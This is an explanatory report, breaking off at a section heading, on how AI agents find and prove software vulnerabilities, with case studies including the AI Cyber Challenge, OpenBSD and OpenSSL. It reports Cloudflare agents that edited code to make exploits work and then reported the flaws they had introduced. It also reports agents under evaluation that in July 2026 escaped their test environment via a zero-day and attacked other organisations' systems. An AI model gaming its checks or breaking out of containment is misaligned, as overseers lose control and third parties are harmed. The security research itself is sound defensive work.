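# How far AI-driven vulnerability discovery can scale across software, networks and physical infrastructure

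## What vulnerabilities are and what has limited the search for them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit, such as handing over a private file or running a stranger's program. AI-driven vulnerability discovery uses AI systems to search for these flaws. Most current work relies on AI agents, which are language models that plan, act through tools, read the results and choose the next step. Older automated tools have found a great many flaws since the late 1980s, but people still did most of the surrounding work. How far AI can extend the search depends on which parts of that work had too few people, and why.

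An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a forbidden effect. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the affected system, who have therefore had zero days to fix it. Once someone discloses a vulnerability, it usually gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each record contains descriptive data attached to a numbered identifier, according to the CVE Program (2020), which runs the catalogue. The number lets a software maker, a hospital and a researcher confirm they mean the same flaw. The catalogue grew by 48,244 entries in 2025, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026).

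The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, an insecure factory setting should generally count as a vulnerability, but a bug with no effect on security or the theft of a machine should not. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) uses "weakness" to mean a kind of defect and "vulnerability" to mean a specific case of it. For example, copying data without checking its length is a weakness, and a particular line in a program that does this where an attacker can reach it is a vulnerability.

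### One flaw from discovery to installation

A small, hypothetical open-source library, Quillview, draws previews of scanned documents. Each document begins with a number giving the length of its title, and Quillview copies that many characters into a space that holds 256. The code never checks whether the number exceeds 256, so a longer title overwrites neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other data it needs.

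In March a researcher reading the code sees that the check is missing. She now has a candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. She makes a document with a 300-character title, and Quillview crashes every time she opens it. That document is a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows a candidate is a real flaw.

She writes privately to the maintainer and promises to publish nothing for 90 days. The maintainer triages the report by deciding whether it is real, how severe it is and who should fix it. He reserves a CVE number, adds the missing check, confirms that old documents still open, and releases a new version in May, when the CVE record also becomes public. A hospital whose document server includes Quillview stays exposed until someone there installs the update. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite evidence that this last step can take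 large organisations more than six months. Remediation is the whole process of writing, testing, releasing and installing the fix.

### What the older tools find and miss

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how it began. One of the three researchers was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and stray characters caused by the rain kept crashing standard programs. The three then deliberately sent random characters to 88 utilities across seven versions of the UNIX operating system, and could crash 25–33% of the programs on any version they tested. Modern fuzzers instead alter existing inputs, record which parts of the code each one reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts.

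The largest record of fuzzing over time comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, typically for about ten minutes a day. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million sessions. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second in 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2% for years. The early sessions were probably clearing a backlog. Later sessions probably kept finding bugs because the code kept changing. An earlier study, cited in the paper, traced 77% of fuzzing bugs to recent code changes. These counts include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, so they are a better measure of how often fuzzing finds bugs than of the security risk.

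A fuzzer can only test code that it reaches, and reaching it usually takes a harness, a small program that someone writes to pass inputs to the right place. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops. After seven years in OSS-Fuzz, it had two active fuzzers that together exercised about 19% of its code, and a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Better coverage would still miss some flaws. One flaw in a widely used library needs an input larger than two gigabytes, while a common fuzzer stops at one megabyte. Bajaj and colleagues describe a Linux kernel flaw that appeared only when two activities overlapped within a very short window. A fuzzer had no sign that it was getting closer until they overlapped, and the flaw lasted more than four years under continuous fuzzing and repeated human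 review.

Symbolic execution calculates an input instead of guessing it. The tool treats the input as an unknown, follows the program along a path, and collects the conditions that the input must meet to stay on that path. A constraint solver then finds a concrete input that meets those conditions. GitHub's article includes a toy web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number the visitor supplies. A fuzzer had run that function 1,910 times without a failure. A symbolic tool would set the divisor to zero and solve for the input, 4,312. The method is limited by the number of paths, since thirty independent yes-or-no branches allow 2³⁰ of them, about a billion, and real programs have far more branches. Bajaj and colleagues describe the method as precise but not scalable, which is why researchers often combine it with fuzzing.

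Static analysis examines code without running it. Some tools look for known dangerous patterns. Others trace data from where an outsider can supply it to where the program uses it, and raise a warning if nothing checks it in between. On Quillview, such a tool could flag the title length without ever opening a document. Static analysis tends to produce false alarms because it covers everything the program might do, including things that never happen in practice. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 analysers from the research literature. Together the tools could detect 161 types of weakness, but most covered only a few, mainly memory errors and injection, where a program treats an attacker's data as a command. The flaws they detected were rarely exploitable. The survey also found that developers mostly evaluated their tools on small benchmarks they had made themselves, so the published success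 rates are hard to compare.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged the Cyber Grand Challenge to test these methods without human involvement. According to Bajaj and colleagues, the task was to find vulnerabilities in programs, generate proofs and patch the flaws automatically. Since every technique had gaps, the teams combined several. The target programs, which the organisers had written for the contest, were much smaller than a browser or an operating system. The contest showed that a machine could handle every step from discovery to repair, at least on software suited to automated analysis.

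### Why experts kept the rest of the work

On ordinary software, the tools mostly produced candidate vulnerabilities. Many were false, which Lbath and colleagues give as the reason that triage, proof and repair stayed with human experts. True candidates still needed more work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a crash may give an attacker no useful control, that useful control may not make a reliable exploit, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-defended one. To repair a vulnerability, the maintainer of Quillview has to remove the cause without breaking documents that worked before. One study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

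Prices give some idea of how scarce the top skills were. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5–7 million for an iPhone zero-day, according to Pesoli and colleagues, who stress that such sums buy exclusive, working capability and not just knowledge of a bug. Google paid outside researchers a little over $17 million in 2025 across its entire rewards programme, about the price of three of those iPhone exploits. The comparison is rough because the two markets buy different things, but it suggests why few attackers could be selective about their targets.

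Researchers' attention was also scarce, and some software was safe only to the extent that nobody capable had a reason to spend a week examining it. GitHub's article describes DjVuLibre, a library for a document format that had mostly gone out of use. Two standard Linux document viewers still included it by default, which put it on millions of machines, but OSS-Fuzz was not testing it with them. A researcher eventually examined it and found a critical flaw.

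Coordinated disclosure, the practice the Quillview researcher followed, developed under these conditions. The researcher tells the maintainer privately and allows a fixed time for a fix before publication. The fixed time was a reaction to slow fixes. Some members of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, had spent over a decade letting software makers set the schedule. Project Zero (2019) recounts that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google (2015) defended 90 days as a middle course between the deadlines then in use. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 vulnerabilities that Project Zero had reported under that deadline.

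Keeping a vulnerability secret for 90 days makes sense only if someone else is unlikely to find it in that time. Lbath and colleagues state this premise explicitly and cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days at a steady rate. Project Zero, however, held that attackers found the same bugs often enough to matter, and Google had argued in 2015 that capable, stealthy groups often already knew of a serious flaw in a major product. This risk was why a deadline was useful. The 90-day norm probably rested on the assumption that rediscovery was uncommon but possible.

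Project Zero also relied on the shortage of exploit writers. It argued that publishing a flaw did little for attackers, because turning a report into a practical attack took substantial further work, and anyone able to do that work had other flaws to choose from. From 2021 it waited 30 days after a fix before publishing details, to give users time to install it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announces that Project Zero has dropped this delay because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so the delay protects nobody. The team now publishes 90 days after a report whether or not a fix exists, with few exceptions, and will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

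The AI developer Anthropic reached a similar view three days later. Under its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), vulnerabilities reported from January 2027 become public after 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. Silvanovich rejects that kind of distinction, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it. That seems right about discovery, but if maintainers cannot fix everything in a month, they need some way to decide what to fix first, and severity is an obvious one.

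### Four ways a search can scale

"Scale" can mean several things here, and progress in one does not guarantee progress in the others. A search can become faster, so that a flaw that once took an expert a month to find takes an afternoon. It can also return more findings. Silvanovich reports several vulnerabilities a week in targets where Project Zero once found a few a year, which is roughly a fiftyfold increase if "several" and "a few" are about the same number. A search can also cover a wider range of targets, which more findings in the same targets do not demonstrate. That would mean reaching less prominent software such as DjVuLibre, or machines whose code is not public. Finally, a search can cover more kinds of weakness. Fuzzing became much faster and found many more flaws, but it remained best at finding those that cause a crash. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss a payroll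 system showing one employee another's salary.

Range matters a great deal when the targets control something physical. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes such as water treatment and power distribution. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) handle much of the direct control. These are industrial computers that read sensors and command pumps, valves and motors in a repeating cycle. A PLC at a waterworks might read the level in a tank, compare it with a limit and switch a pump, many times a minute, for twenty years. Engineers design such a plant around human operators, who watch the readings from a control room and are expected to notice if a tank fills while its pump is off. Alarms should arrive at a pace one person can handle, and the operator can take a pump out of automatic control and run it by hand. The protection also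 depends on attackers being human, since an intruder needs time to learn how a particular plant works. These plants are slow to install updates, and Anthropic makes allowances for critical infrastructure in its new deadlines.

A waterworks is thus a socio-technical system, which depends on machines, people and rules together, and its flaws may not be in any product. If the night shift routinely silences a certain alarm, an attacker could use that habit, but it would not get a CVE record. Such flaws are also hard to test for. Lbath and colleagues leave social engineering and network configuration out of their assessment of AI systems because neither has a comparable check of correctness. An automated search of software can try an input and check the result thousands of times an hour, but in a running plant each trial might damage equipment or cut off someone's water.

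## How an AI system finds and proves a software flaw

Anyone with a copy of a program can run it, crash it and start again, and AI systems that search software for flaws depend on this. They follow roughly the same steps as the researcher who examined Quillview, but many agents work at once on different parts of the code. Conventional software assigns the tasks, stores the results and checks whatever it can mechanically.

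| Step | Starts from | Produces | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | The whole codebase | A ranked list of places to look and kinds of flaw to look for | The flaw is in code that ranked low |
| Forming a hypothesis | One file or component | A candidate | Safe code resembles a known flaw |
| Tracing reach | A candidate | A path from data an outsider controls to the faulty line | A check elsewhere blocks the path |
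| Building and running | Source code and its dependencies | A working copy to test | The build fails, or differs from real installations |
| Proving | The path and the working copy | An input or test that triggers the flaw | The test demonstrates something trivial |
| Removing duplicates | All candidates and proofs | One entry per flaw | Two flaws become one entry, or one flaw becomes several |
| Reporting | A proven flaw | An explanation, the proof and often a proposed fix | A poor explanation makes the maintainer dismiss a real flaw |

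### From a codebase to a candidate

A large codebase does not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the system has to divide the work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with a model it initially shared only with selected partners. The model scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, and one that interpreted raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest scores. Giving each agent a different file also reduced the chance of finding the same flaw hundreds of times. On XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, Bajaj and colleagues instead paired each module they had chosen with each kind of flaw and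 assigned agents to the combinations.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains how the internet infrastructure company developed its method for scanning its own code. At first, agents audited a single repository in one long session. A single run found only about half the flaws that several runs would find, and mostly the simpler ones. After about an hour, the context window filled up and the model lost track of what it had found. Cloudflare now stores results in a database and has each agent use less than a quarter of its context window. The system also tracks which kinds of attack it has tried on each area of the code and creates new tasks where coverage looks thin.

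Once an agent has a file, it reads the code and suggests what might be wrong. On Quillview, it might notice the missing length check. Agents also raise many false candidates at this step, often because harmless code looks dangerous. Bajaj and colleagues saw this in Windows drivers. They had no source code for most of the drivers, so they used a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code from a finished program. The agents tended to fixate on patterns common in decompiled code and sometimes ignored what the driver was for. Having the agents first describe the driver's features and guess what could go wrong, without looking at how the code worked, helped. Restoring meaningful names and data types also helped, but most candidates were still false.

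Cloudflare requires an agent to state who the attacker is and what boundary the flaw would let them cross before it can file a report. This weeds out reports of people doing what they already have permission to do, such as changing a database.

### From a candidate to a proof

Quillview's missing check would matter much less if another part of the program had already rejected long titles. To look for such checks in Windows drivers, Bajaj and colleagues had agents write scripts for a symbolic execution tool, which calculated whether any input could reach the suspect line and trigger the fault. The scripts followed up to three layers of function calls and eliminated many candidates where the agent had missed a check in another function. Cloudflare also traces paths between repositories, since a flaw in a shared library may be reachable only through one program that uses it.

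Sometimes an AI agent's attack fails because developers have already blocked the route it tries. In recent years, human researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates the code that handles web pages, by altering certain shared objects in the browser's more privileged part. Mozilla then locked those objects by default. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla's logs contain many attempts by AI agents to use the same route, all blocked by that change.

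Letting AI agents run the program seems to have improved the quality of their findings the most. In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale. Its current agents write and run test cases, so they can discard guesses they cannot reproduce. The models have also improved a great deal since then, and Mozilla does not separate the two effects. But Cloudflare also attributes its biggest jump in quality to giving agents an isolated environment where they could compile and crash programs.

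Getting a program to run can be the hardest part of the job. Cloudflare lets agents record missing tools or environments, and reruns the task when someone supplies them. Agents made 25,472 such entries across 128 repositories. While testing the built-in software of a Bluetooth device, an agent asked Bajaj and colleagues to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and recommended particular models. The agent also needed a person to handle the hardware, so the search for flaws in such targets can go only as fast as people can set up the equipment.

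A tool called a sanitizer can usually prove a memory error automatically. It adds checks to a program at build time, so that the program stops and prints a report as soon as it uses memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bug reports from an earlier model, and all of them described real bugs. They credit sanitizers for this reliability.

Without such a check, a proof can be worthless. Cloudflare found that some agents edited a program to make their exploit work, then reported the flaw they had introduced. Others wrote tests that showed only that a function for executing commands worked as intended. Cloudflare now runs every proof against the original code. Conventional software checks that the cited files exist, a separate agent tries to disprove the finding, and a different model later judges it again. Mozilla makes one exception to the rule against editing,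 for agents looking for a way out of the sandbox. They may change code that runs inside it, because the test assumes that an attacker already controls that code.

Some valid proofs fail for practical reasons. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest for fully autonomous systems that ended in August 2025. One flaw in the contest was in systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines. The input that triggered it crashed the program only on the second attempt, so systems that tried the input once discarded a valid proof.

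Flaws in a program's logic are harder to prove because the program may run normally throughout. To test whether a payroll system leaks salaries, an agent first has to know who is allowed to see which salaries. In one of the web applications that Bajaj and colleagues examined, an agent reported that one user could reach another's data. The user could do so, but the organisation's rules allowed both users to see the data. This is one reason false reports remained even when every report came with a working test.

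### From a proof to a report

Several inputs can trigger the same flaw, and several agents may describe it differently. Most systems in the AI Cyber Challenge grouped proofs mainly by where and how the program crashed. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that this could merge separate flaws. In one project, five memory errors in the same large function differed only by line number, and coarse grouping treated them as one.

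Comparing every pair of findings with a model soon becomes impractical. Cloudflare's system holds 13,841 findings, or about 96 million pairs. Conventional software therefore shortlists findings that share files, functions or unusual terms, and an agent reviews only those to decide whether a single fix would close several of them.

*TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) observed that developers who recognised the explanation in a final report as wrong would dismiss the entire warning, even if the flaw was real. Cloudflare sends reviewers a working test and a proposed patch with each confirmed finding, so they do not have to rely on the description. Carlini and colleagues ask another agent whether a report is real and interesting, to filter out faults that would affect almost nobody. Professional human triagers then check the most severe reports before they go to the maintainer.

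### What models and older tools add to each other

A language model can compare what code does with what its programmer apparently meant it to do. Bajaj and colleagues found an example in XNU. A comment said that the program should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the condition below it was reversed, so the program reused blocks that were too small. The mistake is easy to see in those lines, yet it shipped in September 2023 and lasted until March 2026. Finding it by fuzzing would have required a harness that varied both the size of the memory and the incoming network data.

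The AI Cyber Challenge allows a more systematic comparison between AI systems and ordinary fuzzers. The organisers planted 63 flaws, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran fuzzers on them under laboratory conditions. The fuzzers found 34, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow a strict format. The contestants' systems found 22 that the fuzzers had missed. The researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models, which could work out a file format from the source code, write a valid file, and satisfy conditions that random changes would almost never meet. However, 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that gave the system a useful hint by pointing it to a recent code change. Both methods missed some flaws, including two that required several steps of encryption or encoding, where the models' small errors built up.

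Fuzzers can also finish work that a model has started. Five of the seven systems passed inputs that almost triggered a flaw to fuzzers, which could alter them thousands of times with little computation. In three systems, fuzzers sent back information about which code they had reached. Bajaj and colleagues used a similar combination on the Linux kernel flaw that years of fuzzing had missed because triggering it required two activities to overlap. An agent identified the functions involved in both activities and directed the fuzzer to focus on them. The kernel eventually crashed, but the crash report did not show the cause, and the agent spent several hours on failed attempts before it had a proof.

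The case for static analysis is less clear. Cloudflare connected a static analyser to its system, but in a month of runs the agents that looked for flaws never used it and instead read and ran the code. Five teams in the AI Cyber Challenge used models to identify possible flaws, often together with static analysers. Bajaj and colleagues depended on program analysis for Windows drivers that they could not easily run. Static analysis is probably most useful when the source code is missing or the program is difficult to run.

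### Three published designs

**TitanCA.** Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency built TitanCA to examine code as developers submit it. It looks at one function at a time, a function being a small named unit of a program, and has four modules:

- Matching compares the function with a database of known vulnerable ones. If a language model confirms that a close match shares the same flaw, the function skips the remaining modules.
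- Filtering uses a model that the team trained on pairs of explanations for the same code, one sound and one plausible but wrong. It flags a function only above a set level of confidence. In tests, this calibration lowered the share of safe functions that it wrongly flagged from 28% to 20%, while it still caught over 77% of the vulnerable ones.
- Inspection stages a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author, a third summarises the exchange and a fourth gives the verdict.
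- Adaptation retrains the detection models on false alarms from a particular organisation. The team left this module out when it scanned open-source software.

An early version ran filtering and inspection side by side. Moving the cheaper filter ahead of the mock trial cut costs substantially, because the trial takes several model calls for every function.

By March 2026, TitanCA had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 zero-days that maintainers confirmed and fixed, of which 118 had CVE records. That is about one confirmed flaw per 600 repositories, which fits a design meant to skim a lot of code at low cost. TitanCA never runs the code, so the maintainer's review is the first real test of a finding. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not say how many reports maintainers rejected, so TitanCA's precision on open-source software is unknown. A flaw that spans several files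 would also be hard to recognise from one function. The project's second phase, which began in March 2026, analyses more of the surrounding code.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, by Bajaj and colleagues, describes a workflow with five phases: reconnaissance, scoping, hypothesis, verification and follow-up such as reporting or repair. The team verified findings with experiments suited to each target, using sanitizers for the Linux kernel and XNU, local copies for web applications, and the devices themselves for device software. The targets were unusually varied and the models were general-purpose, which suggests that the workflow is not tied to one kind of program. People still chose targets, set up tools and intervened when agents got stuck. The paper is an account of experience without controlled comparisons, but it reports that simply asking an agent to find flaws in device software produced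 mostly guesses. Results improved when the agent first identified the device's open-source components and then had to test its ideas.

In the **AI Cyber Challenge**, systems had to work without human help. Seven finalists, selected from 42 teams, ran their systems for about 143 hours on open-source projects written in C and Java. Each finalist had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits. Tasks covered either a whole codebase or a recent change. Teams earned points for proving flaws, patching them, judging static-analysis warnings and linking related findings, and lost points for inaccurate work.

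The top three teams took different approaches. Team Atlanta, which won, combined several independent ways of finding flaws with eight patching agents. Trail of Bits came second with a fixed sequence of small tasks, using mid-priced models where conventional tools fell short. Theori came third and gave its agents the most freedom. Zhang, Park and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the winning team, conclude that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped making progress partway through, probably after one project filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files. A system that applied ordinary techniques reliably could have finished in the top three.

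Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%, although the tasks had changed. Ordinary fuzzing could find more than half of the flaws, so the 86% does not measure what AI added. Most of the planted flaws were also modelled on old ones, so they may have been more familiar than an average undiscovered flaw.

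The systems also found 18 zero-days that nobody had planted, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and produced 11 patches for real flaws. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 during the same period. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, with 12 patched. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found another 83 flaws in real software during a paid follow-up that ended in March 2026.

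DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each success, meaning a proof, a patch, a correct judgment of a warning or a set of linked findings. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, so $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. Excluding duplicates, Zhang, Park and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect. DARPA therefore probably counted duplicates, as one team submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

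The cost per distinct flaw was much higher. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 each, but this overstates the cost of using one system because the seven teams often found the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 and submitted 43 correct, distinct proofs, or $2,400 per proof. Theori spent about $32,000 and submitted 34, or $940 per proof. These sums include the cost of patching, but not the cost of the two years of work to build the systems.

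### A flaw that lasted 27 years

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The flaw was in how OpenBSD handled TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the data it sends, so if part of it goes missing, the receiver can report which ranges arrived and the sender resends only the rest. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998 and keeps a list of the ranges still missing.

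Carlini and colleagues explain that the code contained two mistakes. It checked that the end of a reported range was valid, but not the start. This was normally harmless, because a range that starts too early still covers the same missing data. The second mistake arose if one report closed the only gap on the list and also added a new one. The program would try to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and the machine would crash. This could happen only if the start of the range was below one number and above a larger one, which looks impossible.

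TCP's numbers wrap around, however, like the hours on a clock. We can tell that 11 o'clock comes just before 1 o'clock because they are close together, but when two times are on opposite sides of the dial, either could come first. OpenBSD's method of comparing numbers worked when they were reasonably close, as real ones always are. Because the check was missing, OpenBSD accepted a number so far away that both comparisons came out true.

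A reviewer could reasonably have judged the missing check harmless, or noticed the deleted entry and decided that the program would never reach that point. The danger was apparent only to someone who considered both mistakes along with the way the numbers wrapped. Fuzzing would probably have had difficulty finding the flaw too, because the crash required a live connection with exactly one gap, followed by one of a small set of values out of about four billion, and no earlier result would have shown that a test was getting closer.

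The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Measuring which code a fuzzer reaches therefore doesn't show whether that code is safe. The line failed only if a single video frame had tens of thousands of separate sections, because one section's number then matched the value that the program used to mean "empty". Real frames have a handful of sections.

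The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000 in total. These also produced several dozen other findings, but this flaw was the most critical. OpenBSD (2026) released a fix on March 25, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. heise online, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that the fix took three lines and that OpenBSD classed it as a reliability fix, and questions whether the flaw was as dramatic as it had sounded. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine repeatedly, which is serious for a firewall, but Carlini and colleagues describe no way to take control of the machine.

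## What AI systems have found in real software

An AI system found the OpenBSD flaw after experts had missed it, but one success doesn't show how often the system is right or how much help it had. Published results are hard to compare on either point because some systems only flag suspicious code while others deliver a finished fix, and many of the figures come from the companies that built the systems. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST and universities in France and the United States tried to compare all the published evidence on one scale.

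### One scale for scattered results

The scale is modelled on the levels of driving automation, which depend on how much the driver still has to do. Applied to the search for the Quillview flaw, it would look like this:

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task | The researcher works alone |
| A1 | Advise a person who takes every action | It explains how length checks work |
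| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person sets | It writes the 300-character test document on request |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, with a person preparing each target or helping when it gets stuck | It finds the flaw after someone has built Quillview for it |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help | It receives the code, builds it and finds the flaw |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and recover from its own failures over long periods | It decides to search document viewers and arrives at Quillview |

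Lbath and colleagues rated four tasks separately: discovering flaws, validating candidates, patching flaws and checking patches. They measured correctness by precision, the share of delivered results that the maintainer or another reviewer accepts. A system is "capable" if reviewers accept most of its results and "expert" if they accept them as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where no expert rate exists. The top category requires expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. A system doesn't qualify for a level if most of its results are wrong.

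Reviewers can measure precision by checking every flaw a system reports, whereas nobody knows how many flaws it missed. But precision doesn't count missed flaws, so a system that reported one real flaw and overlooked fifty would have perfect precision.

Each result also has an evidence grade: E1 for the developer's own report, E2 for a report with details that others can check, and E3 for independent confirmation. The table shows when a system first worked without help (A4) at each standard of correctness.

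| Task | Any system, capable | Any system, expert | Open-weight model, capable | Open-weight model, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering flaws | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| Validating candidates | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| Patching flaws | October 2025 | September 2026 | August 2026 (inferred) | Not yet |
| Checking patches | October 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 (benchmark only) | Not yet |

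In early 2024, models mostly performed single steps, such as writing harnesses for fuzzers, in processes that people had designed. Less than two years later, and before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, agents could do all four tasks without help.

The evidence on patching is more limited. The expert rating for patching rests largely on OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partner organisations, which had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. This low rate may make the fixes look more effective than they are, because people usually withdraw a fix when it breaks something, and a harmless fix that left the flaw open might stay in place.

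The evidence for level A5 is an unplanned event in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a zero-day to leave their test environment. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No person had directed them to those targets. Hugging Face and METR, an independent evaluator, confirmed this.

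AI agents did most of the work behind these ratings. The search collected 53,057 sources, and agents marked 9,859 as relevant. They read in full the 1,100 most likely to affect the results and had to support each value with a quotation. A script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources, so those were not invented, though the agents may have misunderstood them. Agents scored every combination of task and level of access twice, and the two runs agreed 83% of the time on whether a system had reached a level.

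Two of the authors then scored 16 combinations themselves and agreed with the autonomy level the agents had assigned in only 10. They wrote down the rules they had been applying, had the agents score everything again, and reviewed the result, this time agreeing on 107 of the 119 steps they kept (90%). Agreement rose partly because the agents were now following the authors' rules. The final map has 128 dated steps, of which 85 are based on direct evidence from real software and the other 43 on benchmarks or inference.

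All the scoring agents were Claude models, and a Claude model received the highest correctness rating. Outside firms had confirmed that model's findings, so the rating doesn't depend on the agents' opinion, but scoring with another developer's model would have been a useful check. A larger problem is that companies have little reason to publish searches that went badly. The map shows when someone first published a good result, and an ordinary user with the same system might do much worse.

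### What individual systems found

The June 2025 date in the table comes from XBOW, an agent that searches web applications. XBOW submitted 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform where organisations accept reports from outside researchers. The organisations had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those genuine. Even if all the remaining reports were false, about 60% of the total would be genuine. However, Lbath and colleagues note that XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the figure reflects human screening as well as the agent's work. Without XBOW, the earliest date for unaided discovery is August 2025, when a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it had reported. Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to any customer, did about as well in May 2026, when outside reviewers judged 96% of its findings to be real.

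OpenSSL, a library that a great deal of software uses to encrypt its connections, is a harder test because its maintainers have already looked carefully for flaws. On January 27, 2026, they announced twelve vulnerabilities, all found by a system built by the company AISLE. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve high in severity, and in five cases the maintainers accepted a patch that the system had proposed. Fort, in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, reports that the system found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 CVE numbers. Fort is AISLE's founder and chief scientist, but OpenSSL's chief technology officer publicly confirmed that AISLE had reported the twelve vulnerabilities announced in January and praised the reports.

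Unlike XBOW's fractions, these show AISLE's share of the flaws that became public, and Fort does not say how many of AISLE's reports maintainers rejected. They also depend on how hard others were searching. A commenter on Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) objected that the remaining flaws matter more than the ones found. AISLE's later work on FFmpeg, the video library, partly supports this. Mythos Preview had searched FFmpeg by April 2026. In August, AISLE reported six more high or critical flaws there, including one that was 19 years old, so it must have been present during the earlier search.

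On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, with at least one in each major browser and operating system. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported that the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone who sees the text later confirm that it existed when the hash was published.

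The figure of "thousands" of findings was given without a total to compare it with, and most of the details were secret at first. The best evidence for it came in May, by which time independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Lbath and colleagues give Mythos Preview their top rating for correctness because of this result.

Anthropic at first shared the model only through Project Glasswing. The project gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model to scan their own code and open-source projects. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It wanted to give defenders time before similar models became widely available, which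 it expected to happen soon.

In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify. The programme includes newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1, but the announcement does not include a count of their findings. Mythos Preview therefore still has the best-documented software findings of any Anthropic model, although it is no longer the strongest.

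### Searching the mathematics of encryption

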